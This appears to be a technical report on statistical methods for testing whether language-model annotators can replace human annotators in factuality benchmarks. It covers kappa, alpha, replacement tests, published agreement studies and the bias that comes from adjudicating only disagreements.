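In the first table, the two labels differ on 26.5% of claims. Of the 2,000 labels, 713 are "false", so two labels drawn at random would differ 45.9% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.265/0.459, or 0.42, slightly below the kappa of 0.44. Apart from a small correction for sample size in alpha, the two measures match only if both annotators use each label the same number of times. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, incorrectly describes them as mathematically equivalent for any two annotators with no missing labels.

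Kappa and alpha can differ substantially. When 5% of the claims are false and the annotator labels 32% false, kappa is 0.14 but alpha is only 0.04. Kappa corrects for chance using each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha counts a difference in those frequencies as disagreement. Alpha seems more appropriate for measuring a model's error rate, because an annotator that uses the label "false" about six times as often as it should will greatly overestimate that rate.

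Alpha can also weight disagreements by size. A researcher might count "true" against "false" as a full disagreement, and "true" against "not enough evidence" as half of one. Kappa can do this only in its weighted version.

### How many claims to check

All of these statistics come from samples, and the samples are often small. If an annotator agrees with people on a share p of n claims, the usual 95% confidence interval is

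p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 75% agreement on 100 claims, the margin of error is 8.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 66% to 84%. With 1,000 claims, the margin is 2.7 points. Kappa estimates are even less certain. A kappa of 0.44 from 100 claims has an interval of about 0.25 to 0.62, which runs from poor to acceptable under the rule of thumb.

Sensitivity is even harder to estimate because only the false claims count toward it. If 28 of the 100 claims are false and the measured sensitivity is 0.80, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.95. If only five are false and the annotator catches them all, its true sensitivity could still be below 0.50. Accurate models make few false claims, so testing an annotator on their answers requires many more claims than the formula for raw agreement suggests.

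The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from the same answer usually aren't. Suppose each answer has seven claims and the annotator's errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.2. Then 100 claims provide as much information as about 45 independent ones, and the margin grows from 8.5 points to almost 13.

The bootstrap is a simple way to allow for this. It draws whole answers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, then recalculates the agreement. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Gold vs. Translation* used 5,000 bootstrap samples and drew single items, because its items were separate questions.

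### Comparing the model with people

Whether 75% agreement between a model and a human annotator is good depends on how often people agree with each other on the same claims. If two people agree 95% of the time, the model is making many mistakes that they don't. If they agree 78% of the time, the model agrees with a person almost as often as another person would.

Researchers have also treated agreement between people as a limit on how well a model can do. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of the emotional tone of tweets, was that this agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. That may be reasonable for tone, which can be judged against little besides human opinion, but it is wrong for factual claims, which can be checked against evidence.

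Suppose each person labels 85% of claims correctly and people make mistakes independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A flawless model agrees with a person whenever that person is right, which is 85% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time agrees with a person on 81.5% of claims. Both models agree with people more often than people agree with each other, so the rate of agreement between people doesn't limit a model's agreement with people or its accuracy.

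The comparison can also make a model look better than it is. Many benchmarks score the model against the majority vote of several people, which is more accurate than any one of them. With three people who are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model that is also right 85% of the time would agree with the majority on 81% of claims. That is higher than the 74.5% agreement between two people, even though the model is exactly as accurate as they are. A fair comparison needs to score the model and the individual person against the same kind of human label.

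### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these statistics comes with a natural threshold for deciding that a model can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this decision. At least three people label a random sample of items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test then works as follows:

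1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
2. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's result, because the model is cheaper, and test whether the model's result is significantly higher than what remains. If it is, the model wins against that person.
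4. Repeat this for every person, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, suppose a model and a person match the other annotators equally well on 80 of 100 claims, the model matches them better on 8, and the person matches them better on 12. Ties count for both, so the model scores 88% and the person 92%. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.15 for skilled annotators, and with it the model wins (p ≈ 0.008) despite its slightly lower score. With the 0.1 they recommend for crowd workers, it would not win (p ≈ 0.09).

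Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, almost every model passed on almost every dataset above 0.3, and almost every model failed below 0.05. They recommend the largest allowance, 0.2, when the human annotators are experts, because experts' time costs the most. This makes sense for a project with a fixed budget, but it lets a model fall further short of experts than of other annotators, which is an odd rule for a benchmark that needs accurate labels.

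The basic version of the test also fails when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose three people correctly label 100 claims, of which five are false, and a model labels every claim true. The model ties with each person on 95 claims and loses on five. This 5-point deficit is small enough for the model to pass with any of the recommended allowances, even though it detects none of the false claims.

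Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' own experiments, on a dataset where humans rated how consistent summaries were with their source texts and 89% of the ratings were the top score. Mistral-7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and passed the test on consistency, even though its scores correlated only weakly with human scores across the whole dataset. The stronger models gave the top score much less often and did far worse on the test.

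To fix this, Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label. The five false claims then count as much in total as the 95 true ones, and the model that labels every claim true fails. Factuality benchmarks should use this weighting whenever false claims are rare.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires each person to label many items, ideally the same ones. Omar, Dror and colleagues point out in *ALTRA-TEST* (November 2026) that this is often impractical. For example, checking the facts in a long document takes so long that a person can complete only a few documents. Their AltRA-Test requires at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them.

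The test draws a bootstrap sample of items and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one randomly chosen label per item with the model's label, and calculates alpha again. The margin for a drop in alpha is a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1. If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, the new alpha has to be above 0.56. The test repeats this several hundred times, and the model passes if alpha stays within the margin in about 95% of the samples.

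This margin limits how often the model can disagree with people. When the model's label replaces one of three human labels, it is part of two of the three pairs of labels on each item. If the model uses each label as often as people do, Omar and colleagues' formulas imply that it can disagree with a person at most 1.15 times as often as two people disagree with each other. If two people disagree on 20% of claims, the model can disagree with a person on at most 23%, and it has to do somewhat better than that to pass because of sampling error.

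Since alpha corrects for chance, a model can't easily pass the test by always choosing the most common label. In simulations, such a model passed at most 32% of the time, and only when human agreement was near zero. The margin is widest when people agree least, so random labels can pass when the human labels are also almost random. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

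They also simulated models, some more accurate than the human annotators and some less. With 200 items and four possible labels, the test passed 98% of the more accurate models and about 1% of the less accurate ones. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the more accurate models. With only two labels, it passed 82% of them with 200 items and fewer with 100. People building benchmarks that label claims only true or false should therefore use more than 200 items, or accept that the test will often reject a good annotator.

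Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that had the model reason before answering, 71 (35%) of the 201 model-dataset combinations passed. With each model's best prompt, 95 (47%) passed. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt. Every model passed when rating restaurant reviews, but none did when judging how persuasive an argument was.

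The figure of 95 is probably somewhat too high. Each model had up to five prompts, and trying them all on the same items gives the model several chances to pass by luck. The test's guarantee against false passes assumes that the researcher chose the prompt without looking at the test items. Researchers should first choose the prompt using separate items.

Models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100, and the median number needed was 111. These figures include only models that eventually passed, so they can't be used to estimate how often a 100-item test would wrongly reject a good model. The pass rates also aren't a good estimate for fact-checking, because none of the 20 datasets consists of factual claims that people checked against the world.

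AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases on the datasets where both could run. They differed most on irony detection, where nine of eleven models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. Without an independent answer key, nobody can say which test was right. Researchers should at least choose the test and its allowance before they see the results.

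*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a stricter alternative, the Statistical Turing Test, in which a model passes only if its labels are statistically indistinguishable from a person's. The test suits studies of human opinion but not fact-checking, where a model that is clearly more accurate than people can fail because it raises the group's agreement.

### What passing a replacement test means

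Both tests use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy. Omar and colleagues were able to check this on one dataset of object and animal photographs, which has labels from many people and the original answer key. The average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed AltRA-Test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people are more likely to be wrong about an obscure claim than about what is in a photograph.

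A model that passes is roughly as good as one more person from the same group, which is a low standard if those people are careless. The annotators for MUCH, for example, spent about ten seconds on each claim, and a model could match them without being accurate enough for a benchmark. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the agreement between people along with the result, and to use a smaller allowance if that agreement is low.

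Even when the annotators are good, a model that can replace one of them may not be able to replace the whole group. A model that is right 85% of the time, like each person in the earlier example, could reasonably pass either test. But a benchmark labeled only by that model would have more than twice as many errors as one labeled by the majority vote of three such people.

More seriously, neither test can detect errors that people and the model share. Suppose 10 of 100 claims repeat a popular myth, and three skilled annotators label those 10 true and the other 90 correctly. A model that gives the same labels ties with them on every claim and passes the Alternative Annotator Test. A model that labels all 100 claims correctly loses to each annotator on the 10 myth claims and fails the test with the recommended allowance of 0.15.

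Omar and colleagues simulated a shared bias, and AltRA-Test still passed only 2% of the less accurate models. But the simulation did not cover the danger in fact-checking, which is that people and the model are wrong about the same claims, perhaps because they read the same inaccurate web page. In the simulation, people and the model each erred on random items, and the bias only made them more likely to choose the same wrong label when they erred. If the only labels are true and false, there is just one wrong label to choose, so this bias would have no effect.

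Calderon and colleagues describe a variant of their test that could help. A single expert labels the sample, and the test compares how well the model and the ordinary annotators match the expert's labels. If the expert spends much longer on each claim and consults better sources, errors that the model shares with the ordinary annotators will show up as disagreements with the expert, but errors that the expert also makes will still go unnoticed.

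## How often models and people agree on factuality

In four checks published in 2026, language models gave the same label as an individual person on roughly 75% to 88% of claims. The 75% that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 grader is at the bottom of this range. Two people labelling the same claims agreed on 73% to 100% of them. All four checks are small, and researchers ran them to justify using a model as the annotator in studies of other questions.

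In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a method for deleting doubtful claims from a model's answers. They used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to decide which claims were factual. To check its decisions, two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore biographies.

In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used gpt-5.6-luna to label the claims in biographies written by a language model. Two people with web access then labelled the claims in eight biographies in each of three languages.

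*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used the VeriScore pipeline to score long answers. To audit the pipeline, two of the paper's authors labelled 300 claims as supported or unsupported by web search results, without seeing VeriScore's labels.

*Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of AI agents hold on to false information. GPT-4o judged whether a short text supported a given fact, and two people did the same for 200 pairs of text and fact.

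| Study | Annotator model | Claims | Model and one person | Two people | Odd one out: model | Odd one out: average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | gpt-5-nano | 200 | 76.5%, 77.0% | 73.0% | 10% | 14% |
| *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* | VeriScore | 300 | 79.7%, 75.1% | 77.8% | 12% | 11% |
| Srey and colleagues, English | gpt-5.6-luna | 109 | 75.7% | 88.1% | 18% | 6% |
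| Srey and colleagues, German | gpt-5.6-luna | 71 | 85.9% | 88.7% | 8% | 6% |
| Srey and colleagues, Hindi | gpt-5.6-luna | 71 | 83.1% | 100.0% | 17% | 0% |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 200 | 88%, 84% | 92% | 10% | 4% |

The last two columns follow from the other figures. When two people and a model choose between two labels, either all three agree or one of them is the odd one out. In Wan and colleagues' sample, the two people disagreed on 16 pairs, while GPT-4o disagreed with one of them on 24 and with the other on 32. On each of the 16 disputed pairs, GPT-4o had to disagree with exactly one person, which accounts for 16 of its 56 disagreements. The other 40 come from 20 pairs on which it contradicted both people. (The figures for gpt-5.6-luna are approximate, because it could also answer "uncertain".)

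GPT-4o and gpt-5-nano each contradicted both people on about 10% of claims, but GPT-4o's average agreement with a single person was 86% and gpt-5-nano's was 77%. The gap arose because the people disagreed with each other on 8% of claims in the GPT-4o study and 27% in the gpt-5-nano study. A model's raw agreement with people therefore depends a lot on how often those people agree with each other.

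Chen and colleagues conclude that gpt-5-nano performs on par with individual annotators, and note that it agreed with the students slightly more often than they agreed with each other. That small difference could easily be due to chance. The model and the second student disagreed on 46 claims, and the first student agreed with the model on about 26 of these and with the second student on about 20. Chance is a less likely explanation for the English result for gpt-5.6-luna, which alone disagreed with the other annotators on about 20 of 109 claims, compared with an average of six or seven for each person.

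### What the annotators read

Agreement should be higher when annotators all check a claim against the same supplied text than when they search the open web, where one may miss a page that another finds. The results for GPT-4o with a supplied text (84% to 88%) and gpt-5.6-luna on English claims (75.7%) seem to fit this.

The other results don't fit it as well. Chen and colleagues also supplied a text, the person's Wikipedia page, and told gpt-5-nano to answer "false" if the page did not clearly support the claim, but the model agreed with the students only 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not say what the students read. If the students used the web or their own knowledge, they were judging whether the claims were true, while the model was judging whether Wikipedia supported them.

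The VeriScore audit allows a more direct comparison because the annotators judged biography claims twice, once against search results and once against passages from the person's Wikipedia article. With the Wikipedia passages, the pipeline agreed with the two annotators on 79.2% and 67.7% of claims. Agreement was no better than with search results, where it was 79.7% and 75.1%, though the search figures also include some claims that aren't from biographies. The annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often with the Wikipedia passages (82.1%) than with search results (77.8%).

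So supplying a text does not reliably raise a model's agreement with people. GPT-4o's higher agreement was probably due to an easier task. The patient descriptions used in its test average about 95 words and the disaster descriptions about 150, and both are far shorter than a typical Wikipedia article. Half of the facts came from the correct description and half from misinformation that GPT-4o had generated to conflict with it, so few cases were probably borderline.

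The even split also affects kappa. When both annotators use two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is simply twice the raw agreement minus 1. GPT-4o's kappas were 0.76 and 0.68, and the two people's was 0.84. (The main text of the paper gives 0.84 as GPT-4o's kappa, apparently by mistake.)

Whether annotators use the same evidence matters more. The VeriScore audit also ran the pipeline's verifier twice on the same biography claims, first with search results and then with Wikipedia. For the base model's biographies, the two verdicts matched on only 73% of claims, and the average share of supported claims fell from 35% with search results to 14% with Wikipedia. Changing the evidence therefore changed the verifier's verdict about as often as two people disagreed over the same evidence.

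A lack of web access could also explain gpt-5.6-luna's weak result in English. The people who checked it could search the web, but Srey and colleagues describe no search tool for the model, so it may have had to rely on memory for details about obscure people. If so, the same model might do considerably better than 75.7% with web access.

In the VeriScore audit, annotators read up to ten search results per claim and were not allowed to search further or use their own knowledge. Their agreement with VeriScore therefore measures how similarly people and the pipeline interpret search results, but not whether the search found the right pages.

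### Peer review claims

The highest published agreement figure is for an unusual kind of claim, the kind that reviewers make about the papers they review. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 such claims about papers submitted to two machine learning conferences. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read the discussion between the reviewers and the paper's authors, then labelled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. A person chose the label when the models disagreed.

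Two people also labelled 300 of the claims. They agreed with a kappa of about 0.96 and resolved their differences. The semi-automatic labels matched theirs on 90.3% of claims, with a kappa of 0.87. Most of the 29 mismatches were between neighbouring labels, such as supported and partially supported. In about three, one label was supported and the other was not supported.

This is impressive for a choice among four labels, but it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. A person chose the label for roughly 40% of the claims, presumably the hardest ones. The discussion also makes the task easier, because a paper's authors often say whether they accept a criticism.

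The same two models then relabelled all 800 claims from the manuscript alone, with a person again settling disagreements. The new labels matched the discussion-based ones on only 175 claims, or 22%. Chance alone would produce about 20% agreement, given how often each label occurs in the two sets, so kappa is about 0.02.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also had five models check the 300 human-labelled claims against the manuscripts, and none got more than 38% right. Answering "partially supported" every time would have scored about 36%. The low scores don't necessarily mean that the models read badly, because the paper alone is often not enough to tell whether a reviewer was right. The manuscript-based labels include 359 claims marked "not determined", compared with 84 for the discussion-based labels. The 90.3% figure does not measure how well models check reviews against papers, but a developer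 who saw only that figure could easily conclude that they are good at it.

### Supported and unsupported labels

An annotator's "supported" and "unsupported" labels can differ greatly in reliability. In the VeriScore audit, the two annotators agreed with each other on 203 claims, and VeriScore matched their shared label on 84% of these. They confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

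| | People: unsupported | People: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore: unsupported | 53 | 28 | 81 |
| VeriScore: supported | 4 | 118 | 122 |
| Total | 57 | 146 | 203 |

When the pipeline and people disagreed, the pipeline had usually rejected a claim that people considered supported. It rejected 28 of the 146 claims that people accepted (19%) and accepted 4 of the 57 that people rejected (7%). The older pipelines that Huang and colleagues tested on research reports erred in the same direction.

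VeriScore seems to have judged the evidence more strictly than the people did. Bad searches are probably not the main reason for the difference, because the people also read search results and found support in them. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues found something similar when they inspected 150 errors that models had made on claims taken directly from a manuscript, and so known to be supported. In 83 cases, the model had the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage did not repeat some small detail, such as an exact count. In 54, the search had missed the passage, and the other 13 outputs were unreadable.

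Annotators could answer "cannot tell" when the search results did not settle a claim, and the researchers counted that answer as unsupported. Some of the 53 claims that both people and VeriScore rejected may therefore be true, so the confirmed 65% also does not measure how many of VeriScore's "unsupported" labels fall on false claims.

The pipeline was still too strict when the evidence was Wikipedia, even though people confirmed its "supported" and "unsupported" labels at similar rates, 76% and 78%. The published agreement and kappa imply that it rejected about 22 of the 54 claims that people found supported by Wikipedia, and accepted about 10 of the 88 that they found unsupported. The gap between the confirmation rates nearly disappeared because Wikipedia supports far fewer claims, which left fewer supported claims to reject by mistake and more unsupported ones to accept by mistake. Like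 precision, these rates depend on the mix of claims, so they may not hold for another dataset.

The audit's 84% agreement rate can't be applied to other sets of claims either. The researchers chose the sample so that each combination of VeriScore's verdict and a separate label for relevance to the question appeared equally often. In actual use, the two verdicts are not equally common. VeriScore accepted about 43% of the base model's biography claims and 68% of its claims in answers to general factual questions. If people agreed with 97% of acceptances and 65% of rejections in both sets, overall agreement would be about 79% for the biography claims and 87% for the general factual claims, with no difference in the pipeline's skill.

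Even these estimates leave out the hardest claims. Of the 300 claims in the sample, 39 were excluded because the first annotator hadn't labeled them, and another 58 because the two annotators disagreed. VeriScore had rejected about half of the sample, and nearly half of those claims were excluded, compared with about a fifth of the claims it had accepted. People evidently find the rejected claims harder to judge too. Some weren't proper claims, and both annotators marked 24 items in the sample this way.

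The strictness lowers scores substantially. If the audit's rates hold for biographies, people would accept about 62% of the base model's claims, not 43%. The researchers say VeriScore's scores are, if anything, too low.

### Language, annotators and sample size

Gpt-5.6-luna agreed with people more often in German (85.9%) and Hindi (83.1%) than in English (75.7%), even though language models usually answer factual questions more accurately in English. There is little reason to think language caused the difference. The annotators could not read German or Hindi, so they judged English translations by gpt-5.6-sol, another OpenAI model, and a mistranslation could create or hide a disagreement. The claims also differed between the languages, and some sets may have been easier.

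The samples are too small to show whether the ten-point difference between English and German is real. The margin of error would be about 11 points even if all the claims were independent, and it is wider than that because the claims came from only eight biographies per language. A proper test would use the same claims in every language, with annotators who can read them.

The two people agreed on all 71 Hindi claims, which is also odd. The claims may have been easier. In the study's main experiment, gpt-5.6-luna labeled only 27% of the claims in a small model's Hindi biographies correct, compared with 41% in English, and blatant errors are easy to agree on. But the model's labels differed from both people's on 12 of the 71 claims, so inconsistent human labels can't explain those disagreements.

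Paper authors served as the annotators in both the VeriScore audit and the gpt-5.6-luna check. Authors know the labelling rules well, which could make them more consistent, but they also have an interest in showing that their automatic annotator works. Hiding the automatic labels, as the VeriScore audit did, reduces the risk of bias. But none of these studies compared authors with outside annotators, and the two pairs of authors had very different rates of agreement, so the size of any effect from using authors is unknown.

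The two-label checks also don't test whether a model can tell a false claim from one that the evidence does not settle. Chen and colleagues told gpt-5-nano to answer "false" in ambiguous cases, and the VeriScore audit merged "cannot tell" with "unsupported". Merging labels can only raise raw agreement or leave it unchanged, because labels that matched before still match and some disagreements may become matches. Designers of benchmarks that use "not enough evidence" as a separate label need to measure agreement on all three labels.

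## When the human labels are wrong

When a model and a person label an item differently, researchers judge it again more carefully to find out which was wrong. This is called adjudication. Models usually look much more accurate after adjudication than their raw agreement with human labels suggested, but the method itself produces some of that improvement.

### GPT-4 and the crowdworkers

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to count factual errors in chatbot answers. To test whether its counts were meaningful, they had paid crowdworkers count the errors in the same answers. The answers came from Falcon-40B, an openly available model, responding to 100 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. They chose this model because GPT-4 found an error in about half of its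 answers. Because annotators can differ over what counts as a single fact, the researchers reduced each count to whether the answer contained any error.

GPT-4 and the workers agreed on 61 of the 100 answers. This is weak agreement, since two annotators flipping coins would agree on about 50. The researchers then carefully labelled 30 of the 39 disputed answers themselves and found that GPT-4 was right on 77% of those 30, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

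If that rate holds for all 39, GPT-4 was right on about 30 of the disputed answers and the workers on about 9. Their overall accuracy also depends on the 61 answers on which they agreed, and nobody checked those. If a is the share of agreed labels that are right, GPT-4's accuracy is 0.61a + 0.30 and the workers' is 0.61a + 0.09:

| Agreed labels that are right | GPT-4's accuracy | Workers' accuracy |
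|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 70% |
| 92% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% | 85% | 64% |
| 80% | 79% | 58% |

Some of the agreed labels were probably wrong, so the 91% probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy. If GPT-4 and the workers made their mistakes independently, the published figures imply that 92% of the agreed labels were right and that both were wrong on about five answers. If they also shared some popular misconceptions, which seems likely for everyday questions, GPT-4's accuracy would be lower still.

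The 21-point gap is the same in every row because an agreed label adds equally to both accuracies. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-4 was more accurate than these workers, even with a margin of error of about 13 points, but much weaker evidence of how accurate GPT-4 was. The workers were also easy to beat, since Mitchell and colleagues describe them as "time-limited". Mitchell and colleagues settled the disputes themselves, although their main experiments relied on GPT-4's judgments, and they don't mention hiding GPT-4's labels when they did so.

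### Experts with hidden test claims

Huang and colleagues tested much better annotators, PhD students who each had a first-author publication in the area they would check. Before comparing verifiers on research reports, the researchers had to find out whether these experts could label the reports correctly. Each expert wrote six research questions, and AI research systems wrote reports on them. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and labelled 40 important or doubtful claims from each.

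About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. They made most of these by altering a sentence from a real report so that it became wrong. The rest were narrow, correct claims that the researchers had checked against the cited source. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them, but they didn't know which claims were tests.

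Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, which is lower than one would expect from motivated specialists. The researchers had altered 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Because most of the claims were altered, the 60.8% mostly measures how often experts notice an altered claim. They caught between 64 of the 120 altered claims (53%), if they accepted all 23 correct ones, and 87 (73%), if they wrongly rejected all 23.

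Either way, the experts missed many errors, but 60.8% is not the accuracy of expert labels on an ordinary report. About 27% of the other claims in the test set are unsupported. At that rate, an expert who accepted every supported claim and caught 53% of the unsupported ones would label 87% of claims correctly.

### Altered claims and natural errors

The results also depend on whether the altered claims resemble the errors that AI systems make on their own. Huang and colleagues based the alterations on mistakes they found in real reports. One alteration swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. Another changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third changed persistence from one of the factors associated with better listening scores to the primary factor.

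Some natural errors in the reports are very similar. One report said positive emotions such as hope had a correlation of 0.798 with student engagement, but the study had measured positive and negative emotions together. Another said a 2024 trial found that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV drug to daily pills. The trial was still running, and the press release cited for the figure didn't mention it.

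Other natural errors have no close counterpart among the altered claims. One report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects in changing conditions. The expert labelled this inconclusive because recent surveys of the field didn't establish it. No single source settles such a claim, and two good experts could label it differently. The hidden claims leave out cases like this because each needs a known answer. Errors in the hidden claims are probably harder to notice than an invented study, but once someone points them out, they are probably easier to settle than ordinary disputes, so auditing may work better on them.

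### Auditing the model's verdicts

Huang and colleagues then had the experts review the verdicts of AI models. They call the procedure audit-then-score:

1. Experts label every claim on their own. These become the first reference labels.
2. A model checks the same claims. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its verdict with evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor, in this case the expert, compares the model's reasoning with the existing case for the label. The label changes only if the model's case is stronger.
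4. The researchers update the benchmark and score the model against the revised labels.
5. The next model starts from the updated version.

The experts audited three increasingly strong systems. They started with SmolAgents, an open-source agent running on GPT-4.1, then moved to DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 and then with GPT-5. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

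Huang and colleagues also published a breakdown of who corrected whom. Its totals match the first audit:

| Expert's first label | Model's verdict | Label after the audit | Share of hidden claims | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 44.8% | 64 |
| wrong | right | right | 22.4% | 32 |
| right | wrong | right | 13.3% | 19 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
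| right | wrong | wrong | 2.8% | 4 |

The experts judged the model's arguments well, accepting 32 of its 40 correct challenges and rejecting 19 of its 23 incorrect ones. Their first labels were right on 23 of these 63 disputed claims, and their labels after the audit were right on 51. Some of this gain may come just from looking at a claim a second time. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with experts who rechecked their labels without the model.

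The expert and the model made the same mistake on 16 of the 80 claims on which they agreed. The audit corrected none of these because it covered only claims on which they disagreed. The two don't seem to have been unusually prone to the same mistakes, since independent mistakes would have overlapped on about 15 claims given how often each was wrong.

Repeating the audit with a different model can reopen some of these claims. The number of hidden claims with the wrong label fell from 28 after the first audit to 13 after the third. Only 12 of the 28 errors had a cause other than a shared mistake, so the later audits must have corrected at least three of the 16 shared mistakes. Repeated audits would still miss any error that every model shares with the expert.

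The audits also took less expert time than the original labelling. The benchmark took more than 400 hours of work by experts and the research team. On the test set, the three audits together accounted for about a third of the expert time, because each round left fewer disputes to settle.

### The bias from reopening only disagreements

When researchers recheck only the items on which a model disagrees with the reference labels, the model's score can rise but not fall, because every item they recheck was already counted as an error. The items on which the model and the labels agree are still counted as correct.

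Medical researchers have long known this problem as discrepant resolution. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, advised against the practice in guidance published in 2007, and the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that it gives biased estimates. In the FDA's worked example, a new test and an older, imperfect test agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A highly reliable third test is then run on the nine disagreements and matches the new test in eight. Counting those eight as agreements raises agreement to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agree, so the new test is right for 212 patients, or 96.4%.

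The FDA points out that replacing the third test with a coin flip would still improve the apparent agreement. In the Falcon-40B comparison, coin flips would have settled about half of the 39 disputed answers in GPT-4's favor, raising its apparent accuracy from 61% to roughly 80%. About 20 points of the 30-point rise to 91% would therefore have appeared even if the adjudicators had been guessing.

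This bias can be measured on DeepFact's hidden claims because their correct labels are known. The first model agreed with the experts' original labels on 80 of the 143 claims, or 56%. In the audit, the experts accepted 36 of its challenges, including the four incorrect ones, so the model matched the revised labels on 116 claims, or 81%. Its true accuracy was 104 out of 143, or 73%. Adjudication therefore reduced the error, from a 17-point underestimate to an 8-point overestimate. A perfect auditor would have made the overestimate slightly larger, because all 40 of the model's correct challenges would have been accepted, while the 16 claims that the model and the experts both got wrong would still have counted as correct.

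### Reopening Factcheck-Bench

Huang and colleagues used the same one-sided check on Factcheck-Bench. They ran DeepFact-Eval on 200 of the claims that the original annotators had been able to decide. The verifier matched the human label on 164 claims, or 82.0%. After re-examining the other 36, they estimated its accuracy at 93.0%.

This estimate implies that the verifier was right in 22 of the 36 disagreements. But according to the paper's appendix, 32 of the 36 probably reflect problems with the human labels, and counting all 32 as correct would raise the verifier's accuracy to 98%. The ten additional cases may be claims too vague to settle, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

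Some of the human labels look wrong. For example, annotators labelled as false the claim that abacus computing doesn't need large amounts of energy. Other cases depend on how one reads the claim. Annotators labelled "Lawson was first established in 1975" true, but the verifier classified it as false because the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939. The Japanese company of that name does date from 1975, so the annotators were right if the original answer was about Japan. A third disputed claim, that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s, is vague and partly a matter of opinion, so it isn't evidence that the verifier was right.

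Nobody re-examined the 164 claims on which the verifier and the original labels agreed. If 5% of those labels are wrong, the verifier's accuracy falls from 93% to about 89%. The original labels in Factcheck-Bench clearly contain some errors, so the verifier's accuracy is probably higher than 82%, but 93% is more likely too high than too low.

The same paper's results on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, give another reason for caution. For 17 disputed claims, experts compared the dataset's reasoning with the verifier's without knowing which was which. They couldn't settle seven, and they preferred the verifier's in only four of the other ten. The verifier's estimated accuracy still rose from 84.6% to 94.7%, mainly because the researchers also credited it with 12 disputes in which the dataset's abstract didn't justify the label, though a label can be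 correct even when the evidence given for it is poor.

On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, the blinded re-annotators agreed with the verifier in 28 of 30 disputes. But they were allowed to use language models as well as search engines, so they may have repeated a model's mistakes.

### What the adjudicators can see

An adjudicator who reads a model's reasoning may find a real error that other people missed, or may be persuaded of one that isn't there. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported statements in news summaries from two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. The human labels in these datasets record whether a summary is faithful to its article, not whether it is true. Where the two models and the dataset label didn't all agree, two of the authors judged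 the summary again. They could see the original label, each model's explanation and the exact words a model had marked as unsupported.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C | GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| QAGS-C | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| SummEval | GPT-5 Mini | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| SummEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

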